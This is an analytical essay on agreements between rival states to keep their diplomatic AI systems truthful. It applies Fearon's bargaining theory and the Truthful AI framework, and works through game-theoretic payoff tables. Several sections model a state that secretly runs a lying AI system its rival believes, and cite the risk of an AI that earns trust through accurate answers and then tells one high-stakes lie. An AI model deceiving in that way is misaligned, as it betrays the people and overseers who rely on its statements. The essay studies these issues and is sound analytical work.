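# Agreements between rival states to keep their AI systems truthful

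## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

A mutual truthfulness commitment is an agreement by two or more states that the AI systems that speak for them will not make false statements to one another. It is a form of arms control, in which rivals cooperate to make war between them less likely or less destructive, although it would restrict what AI systems say rather than weapons. The problem it is meant to solve is much older than AI. Governments in a dispute know things about their own armies and their willingness to fight that the other side wants to learn, and they have good reasons to lie about both.

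Suppose two states dispute a strait, and each conducts its diplomacy through a state AI system, meaning one that makes statements to a foreign government on behalf of its own. During a crisis, the first state's system sends a message that its navy will fire if the second state's ships pass the northern lighthouse. The message may be true, or it may be a bluff, a false claim of strength or resolve made to get a better settlement. The second government cannot tell which, because its rival could have ordered the same message in either case. The first government will have the same problem with the reply. Both governments would rather settle than fight, but neither knows what terms the other would accept.

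### Why states fight when both would rather settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars recur even though they do great harm to both sides. He set aside wars that leaders start out of folly, and wars in which leaders take the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He wanted to explain why a leader who weighs the harm properly would still fight. The two states could have agreed beforehand to the same border that the war produced, and saved the lives and the money.

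His example has two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. If they don't, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that, and both should prefer any split that gives each of them more. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. In whole dollars, the range runs from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

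The general version is hardly longer. Let the thing in dispute have size 1, let state A win a war with probability *p*, and let fighting cost A the amount *a* and B the amount *b*. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A peaceful share for A beats war for both sides whenever it lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists as long as war costs anything at all. (This assumes that leaders do not love gambling for its own sake and that the issue admits of compromise. Fearon grants that some issues look indivisible, such as which prince gets the Spanish throne, but states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another, and he finds this a less compelling explanation of war than the two that follow.)

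The costs of war in this model are relative to the stakes, so a state that cares intensely about the strait has a low cost of war even if it expects heavy casualties. A state's cost of war therefore reflects its resolve, which is its willingness to bear the costs of war over the issue in dispute.

So a deal exists, and states sometimes miss it. One reason is private information: what one state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Go back to the $100 and suppose that each player feels certain of winning. Each now values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives $80 to both. But this only moves the puzzle back a step, as Fearon points out. Two rational governments with the same facts should reach the same odds, so if their odds differ, each must know something that the other doesn't, and both would gain by pooling what they know. Something must stop them. (Two general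 staffs can also read identical facts differently, because wars are hard to predict. He classes that as bounded rationality, outside his account, and truth-telling alone would not cure it.)

Uncertainty about a rival's resolve can lead to war even when both sides agree on the military odds. A state that does not know how much its rival will tolerate must still decide how much to take. Taking more leaves it better off if the rival gives way, but also makes the rival more likely to fight. Under broad conditions, the state's best choice carries some risk of war, unless war would be too damaging to it.

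A state that is simply asked what it would fight for has an incentive to misrepresent the answer, because it wants favorable terms as well as peace. Suppose B announces which interests it would fight for before A makes its demand. If A demanded less after a tough announcement, every B would make one, including a B that had no intention of fighting, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says (provided A does not choose among demands at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The result is weaker if the two states meet in similar disputes often enough to build reputations.

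The July 1914 crisis fits this pattern well. On 21 July the Russian Foreign Minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect. On 18 July the German Secretary of State, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that St Petersburg was certain to bluster. The German Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it stood behind Austria and avoided asking London directly what Britain would do. This may be why the British Foreign Secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany could no longer easily back down.

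Fearon illustrates uncertainty about strength, as opposed to resolve, with the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning and so made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army had become, and a credible account of it might have persuaded the Tsar to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. The second obstacle would have remained even if Russia had been able to trust everything Japan said.

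States can make rivals believe them by mobilising troops, signing alliances, or staking their leaders' standing at home on a threat. These signals work because a bluffing state might be unwilling to take such steps, and many of them inform the rival precisely because they make war more likely. A truthfulness agreement is meant to let words alone convey the same information, so that a state could show its resolve without moving an army.

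The agreement would help much less with the other main cause of war in Fearon's account, the commitment problem. Here a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it, even though neither side hides anything. A state whose power is growing would like to promise its neighbour not to use its future strength to demand more, but no court can enforce the promise. The neighbour may prefer to fight now, less because it fears a later attack than because it fears the peace it would have to accept once the balance of power had shifted. A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

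The rivals in these examples understand each other perfectly. A truthful system could correctly report that its government has no plan to exploit the strength it will have in ten years, but the report would not bind the government in office then.

### Truthful systems and honest ones

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system can therefore state falsehoods that it believes. Evans and colleagues would rather judge statements than beliefs, because nobody can reliably establish what an arbitrary AI system believes, and because a rule about belief rewards anyone who builds a system that believes convenient falsehoods.

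Governments would be well placed to exploit a rule that only required AI systems to say what they believe. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who tells the public something that she believes but her colleagues know is false. The company has arguably lied, although she has not. Similarly, a defence ministry could feed its system inflated figures for its missile stocks, and the system would mislead a rival while honestly reporting what it believed. The same statement would violate a standard of truthfulness because it is false, whatever the system believed.

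Because nobody can build a system that is never wrong, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They also sketch institutions to test systems and judge disputed statements. Negligence depends partly on what information the system had. That is a fair test for a commercial chatbot, but it is a problem between rival states because a government chooses what its own system gets to see. The ministry with the inflated figures could plead that its system had no way of knowing they were false. Evans and colleagues do allow for holding a principal (the person or body on whose behalf the system speaks) responsible if it causes the falsehood, and an agreement between states would have to rely heavily on that provision.

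Claims about a state's resolve are harder to check than claims about its weapons. An inspector could in principle count missiles, but whether a cabinet would fight over a strait depends on its members, who may not have made up their minds. Judging an AI system's statements avoids having to determine what the system believes, but checking a claim about resolve still requires knowing what the ministers intend.

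### What the states would promise

Under the proposal, two or more states would agree that their state AI systems will not make false statements to one another. Each state would be responsible for its own systems, whichever company built them.

The agreement covers only AI systems that address a foreign government on behalf of their own. It does not cover systems that draft war plans, steer drones or answer citizens' questions about tax. It applies to anything a covered system asserts, including how many ships are at sea, whether an order has gone out and what the government would go to war over. It binds the parties only in their dealings with each other, so a state could continue to deceive third countries and its own public without breaching it.

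The agreement would still allow human leaders to bluff. A president could threaten war on television an hour after the state's own AI system had declined to confirm the threat.

Evans and colleagues define truthfulness narrowly, as avoiding false statements, and want AI systems to remain free to stay silent. A system that refuses to say where the submarines are would still be truthful. A government would be very unlikely to sign without that option, given what Japan in 1904 would have had to reveal. Under the narrow definition, a system could still mislead with true statements, for instance by listing the ten brigades that have moved to the border and leaving out that they have no fuel. A broader standard would forbid this, but Evans and colleagues think it is too vague to write precise rules around. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that talk to people, though they expect similarly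 high standards to be useful when AI systems talk to each other, as two state systems in a negotiation might.

No government appears to have proposed such an agreement, and no author appears to have set it out in full. The idea combines work from several fields. Bargaining theory explains what bluffing does, though Fearon was writing about human statesmen. Research on truthful AI supplies the standard of truthfulness, though it was not written with treaties between enemies in mind. The study of arms control contributes the idea that enemies can cooperate on military matters while remaining enemies. Some authors have applied bargaining theory to AI in other ways. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses Fearon's model to examine whether AI systems and humans would fight each other, and recommends, among other things, better measurement of what AI systems can do. He does not model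 a conflict between two states that each use an AI system as a spokesman.

### Why it counts as arms control

Under the classic definition of arms control, a measure qualifies by its effect on how likely and how destructive war is, so a mutual truthfulness commitment belongs if it makes war less likely. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a state's military relation with its potential enemies involves "strong elements of mutual interest" in avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon, who quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls it the most widely used definition. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, adds that arms control need not reduce armaments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control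 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes arms control more narrowly, in simple terms, as diplomacy that limits the use of certain types of weapons, which would exclude an agreement about a machine that writes diplomatic notes.

Whether a truthfulness agreement would make war less likely depends on why wars start. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis argues that if the main objective of arms control is to make war less likely, any theory of it must rest on a theory of the causes of war. The arms controllers of 1960 concentrated on the fear of surprise attack, where a large first-strike advantage might push two peaceful states into war, much as it might push two gunslingers into a fight. A truthfulness agreement is concerned with bluffing instead, but it shares what Jervis calls the fundamental postulate of arms control, that hostile states almost always have important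 interests in common in military policy. He explains that both sides can lose a war, in the sense that some other outcome would have suited both better. The outcomes that both sides would prefer to war make up the bargaining range.

Some early theorists would have disliked the idea. In an essay of the same period, which Arms Control Wonk also quotes, Henry Kissinger wanted control measures to complicate an attacker's calculations and make him less certain of success. Truthful answers about troop numbers would simplify those calculations. This objection has some force when an aggressor is looking for a weak spot, and allowing the systems to stay silent only partly answers it. It has less force in a case like July 1914, where the attacker's mistake was to dismiss a true warning. Truthful systems would also prevent a weak state from holding off a strong one by bluffing. They would make the weak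 state's true threats more credible, but it may have no true threats to make.

A state could join without putting its rival's interests ahead of its own. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that schemes to avert surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy. Evans and colleagues make a similar suggestion about AI. Some powerful actors, they suggest, would prefer not to have their own systems bound but might be "willing to accept that in order to have their political opponents likewise bound". They offer this conjecture in parentheses, while discussing political parties and corporations. Applying it to rival states is an inference, but the bargain has the same structure, with each side giving up its own false statements to be rid of the other's.

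Jervis credits the unprecedented progress in superpower arms control under Gorbachev more to the liberalisation of the Soviet system than to technological breakthroughs or intellectual ingenuity. If he is right, a truthfulness agreement may depend less on clever design than on relations between the states. They may find it easiest to conclude when their rivalry is already easing, and hardest in the sort of crisis it is meant for.

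## A worked model of truthfulness alone, together and faked

A government that could make its AI system truthful might do so alone, do so only if its rival did the same, or merely pretend to. A small illustrative model, built on Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it bargaining game, compares how the government fares under each choice. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short, and nobody has estimated them from real disputes, so only the results that hold when the numbers change are trustworthy.

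### The game

Two states dispute the strait again. The proposer makes one final offer of a share of it, and the responder accepts or fights. The whole strait is worth 100 to each side, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. The responder knows whether its army is weak or strong. A weak army would win the war 30% of the time and a strong one 60%. The proposer knows these odds but not which army it faces.

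War is worth 20 to a weak responder (30% of 100, minus the 10 it loses by fighting) and 50 to a strong one. Each accepts any offer at least as good as war, so the weak responder accepts 20 or more and the strong one 50 or more. The proposer need only consider offering 20 or 50, because anything in between is too little for a strong responder and more than a weak one needs. The proposer would get 60 from fighting a weak responder and 30 from fighting a strong one.

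A proposer that knew the responder's strength would offer the minimum the responder would accept and keep the rest. War destroys 20 in total, 10 on each side, so when the facts are known and the two sides avoid war, the proposer gains the whole 20. Similarly, in Fearon's game, when neither side hides anything, the state that moves first leaves its rival with a deal it barely prefers to fighting. Much of what follows depends on this uneven division.

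DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use a very similar example. One country offers to split some territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. If the second country refuses, they go to war. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, war follows whenever the army is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapted the example from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, which defends the old idea that disagreements about strength cause wars. Critics had called that idea incoherent, and Slantchev and Tarar reply that it needs a mechanism connecting leaders' beliefs to their actions. One mechanism they offer is the risk-return trade-off, the same gamble for better terms that Fearon described.

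### Two kinds of dispute

Suppose the proposer puts the chance of a strong responder at 0.4. If it offers 50, both types accept and it keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the responder is weak and gets 30 from a war when the responder is strong, for an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. It therefore offers 20, and war follows 40% of the time. The responder gets 20 if weak and 50 (by fighting) if strong, or 32 on average. The two average payoffs add up to 92 rather than 100 because a 40% chance of losing 20 in a war is an expected loss of 8.

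Now suppose the responder has a truthful system and the proposer knows it is truthful. The proposer asks the system about the responder's army and offers 20 if it is weak or 50 if it is strong. There is no war, and the proposer averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. The responder still averages 32, so it gains nothing from having a truthful system. A strong responder now gets its 50 by agreement instead of by fighting, and a weak one gets 20 as before.

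If the chance of a strong responder is instead 0.7, offering 20 would bring the proposer an average of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45. It therefore prefers to offer 50, which both types accept, and keep the other 50. A weak responder gets 50 although it would have settled for 20, because the proposer cannot rule out that it is strong. If the responder were truthful, its average would fall from 50 to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50 = 41, and the proposer's would rise from 50 to 59. Truthfulness only transfers 9 from the responder to the proposer in this case, because there was no war to prevent.

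The dispute in which the proposer gambles can be called war-prone, and the one in which it pays up can be called safe.

| Dispute | Chance that the responder is strong | Offer when strength is unknown | Chance of war | Proposer and responder, strength unknown | Proposer and responder, truthful responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-prone | 0.4 | 20 | 40% | 60 and 32 | 68 and 32 |
| Safe | 0.7 | 50 | 0 | 50 and 50 | 59 and 41 |

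The proposer switches from one offer to the other when the chance of a strong responder reaches 0.6. The risk of war peaks at almost 60% just below that point and falls to zero just above it. A responder therefore has a lot to gain from seeming slightly more likely to be strong. It averages about 38 at 0.59 and gets 50 at 0.61.

Ordinary diplomatic messages do not help in either dispute because, as in Fearon's proof, a weak responder would also claim to be strong. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) gives a more general version of this point. It studies incentive-compatible settlements, in which no leader gains by misreporting what he knows. Any such settlement that always avoids war must leave a leader equally well off whatever his private information. In the strait, that means giving 50 to weak and strong responders alike. The proposer is willing to do this in the safe dispute,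 but in the war-prone one it gambles, because giving 50 would leave it 10 worse off than gambling.

A truthful system removes this restriction, because the weak responder can no longer claim the strong responder's 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton also drop the requirement of incentive compatibility once players can prove what they know. Their method is stricter than truthful speech, since it rules out false disclosure altogether. But in their example, the second country has a vulnerable spot in one of two places, and inspectors checking its army would also learn where to strike. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight. A trusted system could say that the army is strong without letting inspectors in.

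The same figures apply when the responder's resolve is hidden instead of its strength. If every responder has a 60% chance of winning, and war costs the irresolute one 40 and the resolute one 10, the least they will accept is again 20 and 50. The proposer gets 30 from a war with the resolute responder and never fights the irresolute one, so the table stays the same. In Fearon's own proofs, the hidden information is the responder's cost of war rather than its chance of winning.

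### Truthfulness alone and together

Suppose that two states, A and B, are equally likely to be the proposer in any dispute, and that war-prone and safe disputes are equally common. If neither state has a truthful system, each averages 55 as proposer (halfway between 60 and 50) and 41 as responder (halfway between 32 and 50), for an average of 48 across both roles.

If both states are truthful, each averages 63.5 as proposer, because its rival answers truthfully, and 36.5 as responder, because it answers truthfully too. Averaged over both roles, that is 50. The extra 2 for each state is its share of the savings from the wars they no longer fight.

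If only A is truthful, it loses the extra it sometimes gets as responder when B is unsure what A would accept, and it still learns nothing about B when it proposes. A gets 55 as proposer and 36.5 as responder, or 45.75 on average. B gets 63.5 as proposer and 41 as responder, or 52.25 on average. The table below lists A's payoff per dispute first.

| | B truthful | B not truthful |
|---|---|---|
| **A truthful** | 50 and 50 | 45.75 and 52.25 |
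| **A not truthful** | 52.25 and 45.75 | 48 and 48 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If B is truthful, A gets 50 by being truthful and 52.25 by not being truthful. If B is not truthful, A gets 45.75 by being truthful and 48 by not being truthful. Either way, A loses 2.25 per dispute by telling the truth, and B gains 4.25. Two governments deciding separately would both choose not to be truthful and get 48 each, instead of the 50 each would get if both were truthful.

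Buyers and sellers face the same problem as rival states, though for states a missed deal may mean war. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* explains that both sides could do better if each named the price at which it would walk away, and they would then never miss a profitable deal. But each has a persistent incentive to misstate that price, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

The agreement's value depends on how often doubt leads to war. Let *w* be the share of disputes that are war-prone. A truthful responder loses nothing in those disputes and 9 in safe ones. Each state is the responder half the time, so a state that is truthful alone loses an average of 4.5(1 − *w*) per dispute. A proposer with a truthful rival gains 8 in a war-prone dispute and 9 in a safe one. When both states are truthful, each therefore has a net gain of 4*w* per dispute, averaged over both roles. When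 *w* is one half, the loss from being truthful alone is 2.25 and the gain when both are truthful is 2, as found earlier.

The dilemma disappears at the extremes. If every dispute is war-prone, a state that is truthful alone neither gains nor loses, and all the benefit goes to its rival. If every dispute is safe, mutual truthfulness leaves both sides where they were. So rivals have strong reason to sign an agreement when their doubts about each other make them reckless, but little reason when those doubts make them cautious.

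The model gives the proposal less support when war would be very destructive, because the proposer is then cautious anyway. If each side stood to lose more than 22.5 from war instead of 10, the proposer would stop gambling even when it put the chance of a strong responder at 0.4. It would offer enough to satisfy a strong responder, and there would be no war. In this model, truthfulness prevents wars whose losses are small enough to risk. Two states that expect a war to ruin them both would gain less from truthfulness, unless they also fear wars that begin by accident or confusion, which the model leaves out.

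Whether both states gain also depends on how evenly they divide the roles. When both are truthful, a state gains 8.5 on average as proposer and loses 4.5 as responder, so a state that expects to make the offer in fewer than about 35% of disputes will lose by signing. Small states with large, demanding neighbours could well be in this position. The two sides together still gain 4 per dispute, so the neighbour could compensate the small state in some other way and still come out ahead.

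The timing of the agreement also matters. Before a dispute begins, neither state knows which role it will have or how strong it will look, and both can expect to gain from signing. Once a safe dispute has started, a weak responder that expects to get 50 would be foolish to sign an agreement that gave it 20.

One way to escape the dilemma is to make each state's truthfulness depend on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton study games in which players delegate their decisions to computer programs that can read each other. The standard example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if its counterpart has identical source code and otherwise defects. Neither player can exploit such a program, and two copies of it cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information. Each player's program reveals that player's information and carries out its part of the agreed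 settlement if the other program does the same. Otherwise it withholds the information and punishes the other player. They prove that players using such programs can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, meaning any outcome that could not be improved for one player without making another worse off.

In the strait example, this would rule out the two cells of the table in which only one state is truthful. Each government's system would be truthful only to a truthful counterpart, so the states would get either 50 each or 48 each. But the programs have to be able to inspect each other, and each government has to be sure that the program it has read is the one running. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of their day could do this, and they present the result as an ideal standard. They also point out that showing a rival the source code might give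 away the secrets that the code was supposed to release only under certain conditions.

### Lying while believed

The table assumes that everyone knows which states are truthful, so the proposer ignores what an untruthful state's AI system says about that state's army. A state would do much better if it lied and its rival believed it.

Suppose both states have signed, B keeps its word, and A secretly runs a system that always claims a strong army. B believes the claim. When A is the responder, it gets 50 in both war-prone and safe disputes. When A is the proposer, B's system tells A the truth, and A averages 63.5. Across both roles, A therefore averages 56.75 per dispute and B 43.25. A does better than it would by being openly untruthful beside a truthful rival (52.25), and B does worse than it would with no agreement (48).

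A lie does most of its damage because it is believed. With no agreement, a weak responder gains nothing by bluffing in a war-prone dispute, since the proposer offers 20 whatever it hears. Under the agreement, the same bluff raises the offer to 50. The proposer's trust makes truth worth telling, but it also lets a weak responder gain 30 by lying. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, which is about negotiators in general, looks for constructive ways to narrow the gap between what ethics demands and what self-interest urges. A truthfulness agreement narrows one such gap, the 2.25 per dispute that a state loses by being truthful when its rival is not, but opens a wider one for any weak responder that is now believed.

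To an outside observer, the agreement might appear to be working perfectly, because B believes A and always offers enough, so there are no wars and the two payoffs add up to 100. If both states cheated and each went on believing the other, each would average 50, the same as under real truthfulness. But a government that knows its own system is lying has good reason to suspect that its rival's is too. Once it doubts the claims it hears, it goes back to offering 20 in war-prone disputes, and the wars return.

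### What keeps a state to its word

No court can punish a state for lying, so the only penalty in the model is the end of the agreement. If A is caught lying, B stops believing it and stops being truthful itself. From the next dispute onward, both states go back to getting 48 per dispute instead of 50, so A loses 2 each time.

Governments care less about later disputes than about the present one, partly because they are impatient and partly because there may be no later disputes. Let δ be the weight that a government puts on the next dispute compared with the current one, so that the dispute after it has weight δ², and so on. The whole loss from being caught is then 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on without end, which adds up to 2 × δ/(1 − δ). If *d* is the chance that the rival detects the lie, a government will keep its word only if

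*d* × 2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ gain from cheating.

A weak responder in the middle of a dispute gains 30 by lying, while the agreement is worth 2 per dispute. Even if detection is certain, the government must therefore value all future disputes together as much as 15 disputes today. This means δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 15, which requires a δ of about 0.94. If the rival detects only one lie in ten, the 15 becomes about 150, and δ must be at least 0.993.

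Whether that is realistic depends on how often the states have disputes. With one dispute a year, a δ of 0.94 means discounting the future by about 7% a year, which many governments might manage. With one dispute every five years, the annual discount rate could not exceed about 1.3%. A minister who expects to leave office before the next crisis may discount that crisis far more steeply.

The condition is easier to meet if the government has to choose its system before it knows what the dispute will be, because a lying system helps it only if it turns out to be a weak responder. That happens in 22.5% of disputes, so the average gain from lying is 22.5% of 30, or 6.75, which is the difference between the secret liar's 56.75 and the 50 of a state that keeps its word. In the last column of the table below, *d* is the chance, in each dispute, that the rival discovers the lying system itself, whether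 or not it has told a lie yet.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | δ needed to deter a weak responder from one lie (gain 30) | δ needed to deter a state from fielding a lying system for one dispute (gain 6.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.97 |

A state gets the benefit of the last column only if it cannot swap or reprogram its system once the crisis starts. If it can, it will face the larger temptation when it is weak and under pressure. The model is therefore an argument for inspecting systems in advance and preventing later changes, assuming that states can find technical means of doing so.

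Suspending the agreement temporarily might not deter lying. If the states restored it after ten disputes, the liar would lose at most 20, so a lie worth 30 would leave it better off even if the rival were certain to detect it. The suspension would have to last at least 15 disputes, and longer for a government that discounted the future at all. A larger penalty, such as trade sanctions, would allow a shorter suspension, but someone would have to be willing to impose it.

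False accusations make things worse, because a state that expects to lose the agreement soon anyway has less reason to protect it. Suppose that the rival wrongly accuses a truthful state with chance *f* in each dispute, and that an accusation ends the agreement. Even a government that valued the future as much as the present would expect the agreement to survive only 1/*f* disputes on average, so the agreement is worth 2/*f* to it. Telling a lie raises the chance of losing all this from *f* to *d*. The expected loss is (*d* − *f*) × 2/*f*, and for this to be at least 30, *f* must be no more than *d*/16. If the rival catches every lie, it can wrongly accuse a truthful state in at most about 6% of disputes. If it catches one lie in ten, the limit is about 0.6%.

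### Why a successful bluff leaves so little trace

A successful bluff lowers the chance of detection because it prevents the war that would have exposed it. Russia learned how good the Japanese army was by fighting it, and a war in the strait would soon show how strong the responder really was. But a weak responder that successfully claims to be strong receives 50 without fighting, just as a truthful strong responder does, so the outcome doesn't show whether the claim was true.

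The proposer could test a claim by offering 20 anyway. A weak liar might well accept, which would expose the lie. But an honest responder would fight, so each test of one would start the kind of war the agreement was meant to prevent.

A state that lies at every opportunity will always claim to be strong, but a truthful state could produce the same unbroken run of claims, because a state with a good army this year will probably have one next year. The run would be better evidence of lying if strength varied independently from one dispute to the next. Averaged over the two kinds of dispute, a truthful responder is strong 55% of the time, so it would then claim to be strong five times in a row only about 5% of the time.

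A state that lies only once is even harder to catch by counting false answers. Evans and colleagues, discussing how to score AI systems for accuracy, warn of systems that behave like a person who wins trust by being extremely truthful and accurate, then tells one high-stakes lie. A long record of true answers about fishing rights and patrol schedules would make the lie about the strait more believable. The chance of detection in the formula therefore has to come mainly from sources other than the events of the dispute, such as spies, defectors, or inspection of the system.

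### If the proposer shares the savings

The dilemma depends heavily on the proposer taking all of the 20 that the two sides save by not fighting, once it knows the responder's strength. Suppose they split that saving equally instead. A weak responder then gets 30 (its war value of 20, plus 10) and a strong one gets 60. In the war-prone dispute, a truthful responder averages 42, compared with 32 if it leaves the proposer in doubt. In the safe dispute, it averages 51 compared with 50. A state now gains by being truthful, even if its rival remains untruthful.

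Averaged over roles and disputes as before, the payoffs are 50.75 for a state that is truthful alone and 47.25 for its rival. If both are truthful, each gets 50, and if neither is, each gets 48. Each state therefore does better by being truthful, whatever the other does. They would not need to promise each other anything if each could make its truthfulness believable.

Some of this comes out of the proposer's share. It gets 58 in the war-prone dispute, instead of the 60 it would have got by gambling while in doubt, and 49 instead of 50 in the safe one. It may therefore prefer not to ask, unless custom or the responder's power to make a counter-offer obliges it to share. The comparison also changes both whether the facts are known and how the sides bargain. It shows how sensitive the result is, but it is not evidence that real states would split evenly.

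They would not have to split the savings evenly. With equal numbers of war-prone and safe disputes, a truthful responder gains on average if it receives more than 22.5% of the savings. Below that share, the Prisoner's Dilemma remains. Real crises seldom consist of a single final offer, so the responder will often get something, though how much will vary with the dispute and with how long each side can wait.

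The form of the offer can also matter. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) compares a state that offers its rival a payment for peace with one that requests a payment, when the rival can only accept or refuse. The state making the proposal has private information, and the amount it names can reveal some of it. The paper finds that offers can produce peace at many prices but cannot make it secure, while requests can make it secure, but only at one price. In the strait, if the state with the secret also named the terms and its system told the truth about its army, the state could keep the whole 20, so it would be glad to be truthful.

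Evans and colleagues give a commercial example of how telling the truth can benefit the teller. The seller of a good second-hand car may be unable to convince a buyer that it is good, and so lose a sale that both would have wanted. A truthful AI system could tell the buyer what the seller knows, allowing them to agree on a price. The strong responder in a war-prone dispute is in the seller's position. Like the seller, it gains from being believed only if the offer it then receives is better than the least it would have accepted.

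A fairer split does not remove the temptation to cheat. A weak responder that other states believe can claim to be strong and get 60 instead of 30, so a successful lie is still worth 30. The penalty is only slightly larger than before. A state caught lying would lose its credibility, while its rival would go on telling the truth because doing so still benefits it. The liar's average would fall from 50 to 47.25. A government certain of being caught would have to care about 11 more disputes, instead of 15, for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Sharing the savings can therefore give states a reason to want credible systems without an agreement, but they would still need a way to check each other's systems.

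### Strong states that pretend to be weak

In the strait only a weak responder has a reason to lie, but Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows that a strong state can have one too. A strong state wants its rival to know its strength while they are bargaining, because it will get better terms. If they end up fighting, it would rather the rival had thought it weak, because it can then take the rival by surprise. In Slantchev's model, which also has a single final offer, a strong state may pretend to be weak before the war.

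In the strait model, a strong responder does equally well by telling the truth or pretending to be weak. If it tells the truth, the proposer offers it 50. If it pretends to be weak, the proposer offers it 20, which it refuses, and it gets 50 by fighting. Any military benefit from surprise would therefore make pretending the better choice. If surprise raised the responder's chance of winning from 60% to 65%, war would be worth 55, and it would conceal its army and fight. To prevent this, an agreement would have to ban understating strength as well as exaggerating it, and the proposer would have to offer a truthful strong responder at least as much as it could expect from a surprise attack.

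The model also leaves out everything before and after the offer, including the decision to build an army and the commitment problems that can wreck a deal even between states that know all the facts. It assumes that systems answer the questions put to them. A system allowed to decline could protect a weak responder only by declining when the army was strong as well, since, as Evans and colleagues observe, a refusal reveals nothing only if it is consistent.

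## Formal results on when more truth does not bring peace

In the strait model, a proposer that knows what army it faces never goes to war, because a deal that suits both sides is always available and both sides keep it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this assumption a blind spot in most formal work on war. Modellers usually start from a game in which informed states would settle, then add private information to make war possible, so better information always seems to prevent it. Powell studies why states fight even when they know everything about each other.

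### Informed states that still fight

Suppose that the strait yields 100 a year in tolls, and that each state values next year's tolls at 95% of this year's. All the tolls from now on are then worth 2,000 today. A war would give the winner the whole strait for good, but would destroy 20% of its value. One state is rising. It would win a war 30% of the time this year and 70% of the time from next year on, and both sides know it. (The numbers are invented, but the model is Powell's.)

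If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a strait worth 1,600, or 1,120 on average. If it waits, it can get at most the strait's full value of 100 this year. From next year, the rising state could get an average of 56 a year by fighting (70% of 80), so it will leave the declining state at most 44 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 936, so the declining state attacks.

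The war destroys 400. Both states would have done better with a permanent division of 60 a year for the declining state and 40 for the rising one, but nothing would stop the rising state from demanding more than 40 next year. If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 40%, waiting would be worth up to 1,392 to the declining state, and there would be no war.

Powell's general condition compares the speed of the shift with the waste of war. Let *B* be the value of everything in dispute from now on, let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what the rising and declining states can each secure by force at time *t*, and let δ again be the weight on the next period. Bargaining breaks down when

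δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side is the rising state's gain in power over one period, and the right side is what both states would save by not fighting. In the example, the gain is 584 and the saving is 400. No term in the condition depends on what either side believes, so truthful systems would not change it. Truthful systems could even cause such a war. If a rising state's system truthfully described a secret weapons programme, its rival might learn of the shift in power in time to attack.

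Powell finds the same mechanism in several other kinds of war. A state that passes up the chance to strike first may give its rival a large advantage. Territory such as the Golan Heights makes whoever holds it stronger, so conceding it invites larger demands later. He also disagrees with Fearon about issues that cannot be divided. If the strait had to go whole to one side and each had an even chance of winning a war, both would rather toss a coin for it, which gives the same odds without the destruction. A deal exists, but the loser of the toss could still fight. Even when power is not shifting, a state may prefer one war that could remove a threat to paying forever for a large army to deter it.

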